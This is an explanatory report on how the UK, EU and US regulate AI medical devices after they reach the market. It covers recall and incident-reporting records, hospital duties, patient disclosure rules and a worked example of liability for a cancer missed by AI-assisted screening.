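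That gives the FDA a source of information besides the company, whereas the MHRA relies on voluntary reports for this. But it helps detect drift only if the hospital connects the death to the device, and a patient whose cancer was missed may die years later in a different hospital.

A company that finds a fault usually begins a recall itself, but the FDA can order one if the device is likely to cause serious harm or death. A software recall seldom involves sending anything back, and the company might instead issue a patch, switch off a feature or warn users about a limitation. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes, with Class I the most serious, which is the reverse of the order it uses for devices.

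The FDA can require studies after a device reaches the market. It can make them a condition of approval for the highest-risk devices, and under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act it can order surveillance of some Class II and III devices, including those whose failure would probably have serious health consequences. In January 2024 it authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps family doctors assess suspicious moles. It required the manufacturer to do further testing after sale in patient groups that were scarce in the original studies, which included few melanomas in people with darker skin.

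This power is useful because it makes a company look for a specific weakness, but most AI devices reach the American market without such a condition. Although the FDA has the longest list of authorised AI products, in September 2025 it was evidently still looking for a way to measure how AI devices perform in real use. It asked the public how to do this, including how to detect drift.

### What American recalls and incident reports reveal

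Researchers have studied the American records more than any others, largely because the FDA publishes them.

In August 2025 Branden Lee and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Health Forum* of 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices, or about 6%. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

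The early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed faults that users found quickly. They are a poor measure of drift, which takes time to develop and may never lead to a recall. A product on the FDA's list may be a whole scanner with one AI feature, so some recalls could concern parts unrelated to AI. The 890 devices without a recall include ones that work well and ones with faults nobody has noticed.

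In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Boris Babic and colleagues found 943 incident reports for 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five products accounted for over 98% of those reports, so the great majority of devices had none. Users probably didn't recognise or didn't report mistakes, since hundreds of AI products are unlikely to have operated for years without a serious one. The researchers also argued that the FDA's reporting system, designed for conventional devices, has no good way to describe problems such as a change in the patients that a tool examines.

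Even when someone files a report, it may not show whether AI contributed to the incident. Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports on AI-enabled devices for a 2024 paper in the same journal. They judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the incidents, about a quarter. Another 148 reports, about a third, contained too little information to tell.

None of these studies can measure how often AI devices fail, because the FDA's records don't show how many patients each device has been used on. But they do give the National Commission good reason to want performance reports as well as incident reports. The United States has had compulsory reporting and a public database for decades, and its records still show little about whether AI tools stay accurate.

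### Public databases and penalties

The United States publishes the most information, and anyone can search its incident reports, in a database long known as MAUDE, and look up recalls and the list of authorised AI devices. The EU's database, Eudamed, became compulsory in stages. Since 28 May 2026 manufacturers have had to register new devices in it, but that step did not include the part for serious incidents. The AI Act's public database won't fill the gap, because it covers other high-risk systems but not medical devices.

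| Where | What the public can search | What is missing | Main financial penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | registered devices and manufacturers' safety notices | incident reports for a named device | a court can impose an unlimited fine in England and Wales |
| EU | registered devices and certificates | a full public record of serious incidents | national fines under device law; up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act |
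| US | incident reports, recalls and AI devices | how many patients each device has examined | civil penalties of about $35,000 per violation, up to about $2.4 million in one proceeding |

Britain can impose an unlimited fine only by prosecuting the company and proving the offence beyond reasonable doubt, although the fine looks like the harshest penalty in the table. Prosecution is slow and expensive, and it makes little sense for a late report. Coates describes a proposal to let the MHRA itself fine manufacturers that break the law and put patients at risk. That power would need legislation, and the published proposals don't include an amount.

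EU device law leaves fines to the member states. Germany, for example, caps most of its administrative fines for device offences at €30,000, a small sum for a large company. The AI Act's maximum fine is far higher, but it can't apply to breaches of the high-risk duties on devices until those duties begin in 2028.

Regulators also have stronger tools than fines. The MHRA can order a company to correct a breach, suspend sales of a device or require a recall. The FDA can ask a court to stop production or seize products. A six-month sales ban would probably hurt a company with one AI product more than any fine.

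All these powers depend on somebody finding the problem. A company that measures its tool's accuracy may discover a fault, report it and face a recall, while a competitor that never checks has nothing to report. The MHRA could remove the competitor's advantage by fining companies for failing to collect performance data, even when it can't show that a patient was at risk. If the new fines require proof of risk, as Coates's description suggests they might, the competitor that never checked would be the hardest to fine.

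## What must hospitals and clinicians do, what are patients told, and who answers for harm?

A hospital can make a sound AI tool unsafe, for example by connecting it to a scanner that nobody tested it with, or by giving it to staff who don't know its limits. Fining the manufacturer won't fix that. The National Commission therefore wants hospitals, clinicians and regulators to have clear responsibilities too. These recommendations go further beyond product law than its others.

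### Who does what once a tool is installed

HTN describes a "shared-responsibility model" that relies heavily on the contracts between manufacturers and hospitals. An imaginary contract for breast screening software might include these terms:

| Problem | The manufacturer agrees to | The hospital agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital upgrades its scanners | test the software with the upgrade and supply new settings | give a month's notice and pause the software in the meantime |
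| An update changes the results | explain the update in advance and keep the old version available | try the update on stored scans first |
| The software misses cancers | report its sensitivity for each group of patients | send back the final diagnoses |
| Staff trust the software too much | explain where it tends to fail | train staff and give them time to check |

The terms on scanner upgrades would have dealt with the Scottish problem, where an upgrade tripled the number of women the software flagged.

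The contracts are meant to keep frontline staff from being solely responsible for a tool's safety, and there is good evidence that staff can't ensure it alone. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were right about 45% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Telling radiologists to check every result is therefore a weak safeguard on its own.

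But a small hospital may have to accept a large supplier's contract terms, and a radiologist or patient generally can't enforce a contract between the two. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, warns in its guidance that a hospital without suitable terms may end up with additional liabilities. It published the guidance in September, on the same day as the National Commission's report.

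With the planned AI readiness toolbox, hospitals would judge their own readiness, including which risk controls a product needs and how to govern its use. Hospitals that share their methods would get access to those of others. The scheme is cheap and could spread good practice quickly. But a hospital under pressure to cut its waiting list has a reason to judge itself ready, much as a manufacturer has a reason to put its own product in Class I.

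NHS Resolution wants staff to learn what an AI tool is for, what data it uses and where it may fail. The MHRA says the Royal College of Radiologists has promised a national lecture series on AI for all doctors. Training can't fix a confusing screen, so the National Commission also wants the MHRA to advise manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people actually use a device. HSSIB, the safety investigator, particularly welcomed this.

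### What English hospitals must already do

Sharing responsibility is less new than it sounds. Two NHS standards already divide the work of making health IT safe in England. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Both have a statutory basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and NHS England treats them as mandatory. Under DCB0160, a hospital must:

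1. appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician with training in this work
2. list the ways in which the system could harm patients
3. judge how likely and how serious each one is, and reduce the risks that are too high
4. set out the evidence in a safety case before the system goes live
5. review the evidence when the system changes

The standards cover health IT whether or not it is a medical device, so a simple note-taking tool that falls outside device law still needs a safety case before an English NHS hospital uses it. NHS England's purchasing checklist, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, also covers data protection, security and ease of use. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects English healthcare providers, enforces a general duty to use safe equipment safely. It can prosecute a provider whose failure causes avoidable harm.

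These rules address part of the doctors' complaint about note-takers, but no outside body has to approve a hospital's safety case. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own arrangements. The standards don't cover a person who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home, because no healthcare organisation is involved.

Some staff will use AI tools that their hospital never approved. NHS Resolution says its schemes still cover negligence claims if the employee was treating NHS patients as part of the job, but they won't pay to defend a criminal charge of gross negligence. It also advises hospitals to record which version of each tool they were using at a particular time, and why clinicians followed or overrode the tool's advice.

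### Hospitals under the EU AI Act

From August 2028, EU hospitals that use high-risk AI devices will have their own duties under the AI Act. A hospital will have to:

- follow the manufacturer's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and if it appears dangerous, stop using it and tell the manufacturer and the authorities
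- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them

This EU list overlaps with DCB0160, the NHS standard that requires hospitals to assess a system's risks before switching it on. The EU list is more specific about oversight, logs and when to stop using a system. The AI Act also covers private hospitals and self-employed doctors. Breaking these duties can lead to a fine, but each member state decides how far to fine public bodies, so some public hospitals may face small fines or none.

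The National Commission's model adds the contracts, the toolbox and the shared collection of methods, which could make a real difference. But the EU legislated on hospitals' duties two years before the UK government accepted a plan.

### Hospitals in the United States

The main federal rule for American hospitals bars discrimination through decision tools, from AI systems to paper flowcharts. It is part of the regulations under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. In October 2025 a federal court struck out other parts of these regulations, on gender identity, but left the duty on decision tools in place.

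British law has a less specific version of this rule. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies, including NHS trusts, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force hadn't done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A hospital that buys a skin cancer detector without asking how it performs on dark skin could face the same argument.

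American hospitals also benefit from the disclosure rule for vendors of certified patient record systems. Vendors must provide 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool, such as how they chose the training data and tested for fairness. The health department took comments until February 2026 on its proposal to drop this requirement. Dropping it would make it harder for hospitals to find out whether a tool discriminates, although they would still have a duty to try.

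The broadest American document on hospitals' use of AI is voluntary guidance that the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, monitoring, the reporting of safety problems, bias and staff training. The National Commission's list for hospitals, which came a year later, is similar. The guidance could become influential if the Joint Commission makes it a condition of accreditation.

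### What the public wants

The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) surveyed 8,000 members of the UK public and 2,000 NHS staff in August and September 2025. Among the public, 55% said that technology improves the quality of care. People were more cautious about AI, with 38% thinking it will improve care and 19% thinking it will make care worse, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI*. Only 49% would use a proposed AI "Doctor in Your Pocket" for non-urgent problems, and 32% would not.

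When asked about trade-offs, people in the survey consistently put safety, human oversight and strong regulation ahead of speed. Their answers are a reasonable guide to first reactions across the country, but most respondents will have had little time to think about how AI works or what harm a delay might do.

The 78 people at the Health Foundation and Ipsos workshops had much more time. Researchers chose participants who broadly reflected the population, and the workshops took place online and in person. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) combines the workshop findings with the polling and concludes from each that people largely support AI in healthcare if there are strong safeguards.

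According to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, the participants generally expected an AI tool to do at least as well as the relevant clinician, "given enough time in a real-world setting". This standard for accuracy is demanding because clinicians often don't have enough time. A tool that does better than a rushed doctor but worse than an unhurried one would fail it, even though it might still help patients.

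Participants wanted stricter rules for diagnosis than for administration, with strong oversight of both. They valued speed for shortening waiting times, but only once accuracy and oversight were assured. They also wanted continuous monitoring, clear accountability and a regulator that can step in. These wishes closely match the National Commission's recommendations, which is less surprising given that the Health Foundation was the Commission's research partner.

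### Will patients know when AI is involved?

Patients told the National Commission that they want to know when AI is used in their care. The Commission responded with what the MHRA calls a "new expectation to be informed" and a "proportionate approach" to informing people. In October the government promised "new commitments to keep patients informed". But an expectation is weaker than a legal right, and the MHRA doesn't say in its summary what patients could do if nobody told them.

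Existing British law covers only parts of the problem. Hospitals must explain in general terms how they use personal data. People have extra rights when a computer alone makes a significant decision about them, but these won't normally apply to a scan that a radiologist also reads. Since the Supreme Court's 2015 *Montgomery* decision, doctors have had to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment, but no court has settled whether the use of AI is one. English healthcare providers must also tell patients about serious safety incidents. This duty of candour applies if AI contributed to the harm, but it helps only if the hospital notices the incident.

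A proportionate approach makes sense. A hospital might use AI to schedule appointments, sharpen an MRI image, write up a consultation and look for a stroke. If patients had to read a separate notice for each, they would probably ignore them all. A poster or web page could cover scheduling and image processing, while a clinician could tell patients in person about AI that affects their diagnosis.

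The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use certain high-risk systems to tell people when the system makes or helps make a decision about them, but this duty doesn't cover most AI medical devices. It applies only to a list of uses that includes recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage, while most AI medical devices count as high-risk under the Act's provisions on regulated products. The same limit applies to the Act's right to an explanation of a decision and to the duty on public services to assess a system's effect on people's rights before using it. A hospital in Paris could therefore use AI to look for cancer on a scan without any duty under the AI Act to tell the patient.

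One duty to inform people does apply to medical devices. People must generally be told when they are dealing with an AI system. This rule covers a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms, but not software that works in the background. EU member states can go further, as Italy has done.

Some American states also require disclosure. When healthcare providers in California use generative AI to create clinical messages to patients, they have had to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human since January 2025. The disclaimer isn't needed if a licensed professional reads and reviews the message first. Texas has broader rules. Since September 2025, practitioners there have had to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. Since January 2026, a second law has required providers to disclose AI used in a patient's care or treatment. The disclosure must be made by the date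 of treatment except in an emergency.

Texas and Italy both gave patients a legal right to be told about AI before the UK government had accepted a recommendation to tell them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws such as Texas's in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

### A missed cancer in England

Suppose a woman has a chest X-ray at an NHS hospital in England in March 2027. AI software flags nothing suspicious, and the radiologist agrees. Fifteen months later, another doctor diagnoses her with lung cancer, and specialists can see a small tumour on the original image.

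She would probably sue the NHS trust that runs the hospital. She can't sue the AI, because it has no legal personality, and NHS Resolution says claims are far more likely to target the treating NHS organisation than the developer. The trust is liable for its employees' negligence, and it also has a "non-delegable" duty to patients, which means it can't pass responsibility for their care to someone else. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that a trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability merely by arguing that the tool was defective.

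She must then show that somebody was negligent. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did. *Bolitho*, from 1997, adds that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. The answer will depend on what happened at the hospital:

- If the radiologist barely looked at the image because the software had cleared it, she has a strong case.
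- If the hospital ignored a warning that the software didn't work with its X-ray machine, she has a strong case against the trust, even if the radiologist was careful.
- If the tumour was so faint that many competent radiologists would have missed it, and the hospital had chosen and checked the software properly, she will probably lose.

The radiologist might instead have overruled software that had correctly found the tumour. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that the Commission asked who should be liable in that situation and when a professional wrongly trusts the AI. The *Bolam* test would apply to both. A radiologist could even be negligent for not using AI if it became so good at finding tumours that there was no logical reason to leave it out.

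She must also prove that the negligence caused her harm. Suppose prompt treatment would have given her a 60% chance of surviving for ten years, and the delay has reduced it to 30%. Because 60% is more than half, the court will accept that she would probably have survived. If prompt treatment would have given her only a 45% chance, the court will find that she would probably have died anyway, and it won't compensate her for the chance she lost. The House of Lords confirmed this rule in 2005, in a case where a late diagnosis had cut a man's chance from 42% to 25%. She may still be compensated for other effects of the delay, such as harsher treatment.

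Causation is harder to prove if the hospital has since updated its AI software, because it may no longer be possible to find out what the old version would have shown if staff had used it properly. This is a good reason for NHS Resolution's advice to keep records of versions.

### When the software was at fault but nobody at the hospital was

The patient is in the worst position when the software was wrong but the hospital and the radiologist both behaved reasonably. Clyde & Co expects the trust to argue that it did not breach its duty, and without a breach her claim fails. It is uncertain how that argument fits with the trust's non-delegable duty, and no court has yet decided a case like this.

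She could sue the developer for negligence instead. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that developers of narrow, task-specific tools may often owe a duty of care to the people affected. Developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable when somebody else builds a badly tested product on their model. But she would have to prove that the developer was careless, and the company holds most of the evidence.

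The Consumer Protection Act 1987 is supposed to solve this problem, because it makes a producer liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. However, it probably covers only tangible products, and it is hard to see why a patient's rights should depend on that. She may be able to use the Act if the software came built into the X-ray machine, but probably can't if the hospital used the same software over the internet.

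Even if the Act applies, she has to show that the software was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. She would need evidence that this version performed worse than it should have. One missed cancer isn't enough, because a tool with a stated detection rate of 90% will miss some. Her right to sue under the Act also ends ten years after the producer supplied the product, which can be too soon for slow-growing disease.

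In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, concluded that English law can largely deal with AI harm without a special set of liability rules. But Browne Jacobson reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents in every group that answered the National Commission's call for evidence called the liability framework insufficient or saw significant gaps in it. Both views may be right, because existing law can be clear about a patient's claim and still leave her without compensation.

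### The same cancer under the new EU directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Suppose the X-ray was taken in an EU country that had put the directive into national law, and the hospital was using software that first went on sale in 2027.

Software would count as a product however the hospital obtained it, including over the internet. If the patient presented a plausible claim, the court could order the developer to disclose evidence, and presume that the software was defective if the developer refused. The court could also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and her injury, if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and she had shown that the one to be presumed was likely. The developer could try to disprove either. Manufacturers are also responsible for defects caused by updates they control,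 so a developer could be liable if it retrained the model badly.

She would still have to overcome the problem of the 90% tool, because a missed cancer doesn't by itself prove a defect in Paris or in Leeds. Claims against the hospital would depend on national law, since in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

The UK may end up with similar rules. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describe the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose". On 8 October 2026, two days after the government accepted the 44 recommendations, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation on replacing much of it. Law Commission's *Product liability* sets out the proposals, which resemble the directive:

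| Question | England now | New EU directive | Law Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is software a product if the hospital gets it over the internet? | probably not | yes | yes |
| Can a court presume a defect? | no | yes, in some difficult cases | yes, in exceptionally difficult cases |
| What is the final deadline for a claim? | 10 years | 10 years, or 25 if the injury is slow to appear | 25 years for harm that is slow to appear |

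The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Parliament would then have to change the law, so an English patient harmed in 2027 is unlikely to benefit.

### What the redress recommendation would change

The National Commission recommends meetings of health organisations, with the aim of giving patients redress if their care "falls below what is reasonably expected". The meetings might lead to a single place to complain, or to an agreement that the NHS pays the patient first and then recovers the money from the manufacturer.

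The recommendation would not change the *Bolam* test, the rules on causation or the definition of a product. Its wording is also close to the test for negligence. The woman whose hospital did everything right is the patient who most needs a new form of redress, but the recommendation may not cover her because she has arguably received the standard of care that people reasonably expect.

Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed the National Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", blamed for faults they can't control. But it was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendations on product liability law. Medical Protection has an obvious interest in moving costs from doctors to developers, and NHS trusts, rather than individual doctors, pay most claims over hospital care. Still, a radiologist can lose her reputation because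 of software she wasn't allowed to test, and developers have less reason to prevent mistakes if they rarely have to pay compensation for them.

The British package is wider than any single EU or American law because it covers hospitals, training, patient information and redress together. But much of what it adds is contracts, toolboxes and meetings. The EU has gone further than the UK on hospitals' duties and compensation for faulty software, and Texas has gone further on telling patients, because both have passed laws on these points while the UK government has so far only accepted recommendations.

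### Does the NHS have enough people to do this?

Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, welcomed the National Commission's report but said "the real test" was whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to implement and monitor AI at scale. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, argues that much of the hoped-for innovation can't happen without trustworthy institutions to evaluate and deploy AI.

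Recent experience supports them. In 2023 NHS England gave £21 million to groups of hospitals, covering 66 trusts, to buy AI for chest scans. Angus Ramsay and colleagues at University College London reported in *eClinicalMedicine* in 2025 that contracts took four to ten months longer than planned. By June 2025, a year and a half after the contracts should have been complete, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools with patients. Busy staff struggled to find time for the project, and some were sceptical of it. These delays arose just in getting the tools into use, even though the hospitals had dedicated money and national support.

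Monitoring takes longer because it continues for as long as a tool is in use. Suppose a trust uses 20 AI tools and each takes two working days a month to check. That is 480 days a year, or slightly more than two full-time posts. England has about 200 NHS trusts, so it would need over 400 people. The NHS employs well over a million, so finding that many is possible, but they would need to understand both statistics and clinical work. Radiologists are the obvious candidates to check imaging tools, but the Royal College of Radiologists estimated in 2025 that the UK had 29% fewer of them than it needed.

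Hospitals could save effort by letting a national team measure the software's sensitivity. Each hospital would then check only that its own equipment works with the software and that staff use it properly.

The government has responded to the capacity problem mostly with methods and planning. In the October release, the MHRA points to the monitoring tests in the third phase of the AI Airlock and the roadmap due by spring 2027. James Frith, the health innovation minister, calls the reform a "continually-evolving process". But the AI Airlock's extra funding is only for testing, and hospitals will still need staff to apply the findings.

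If the roadmap gives hospitals monitoring duties without those staff, the new contracts could increase their legal risk. A trust that had promised in writing to check its software every month but hadn't done so would have a weak defence if a patient sued over a missed cancer. Compensation would then offset some of the money the NHS saved by not monitoring.
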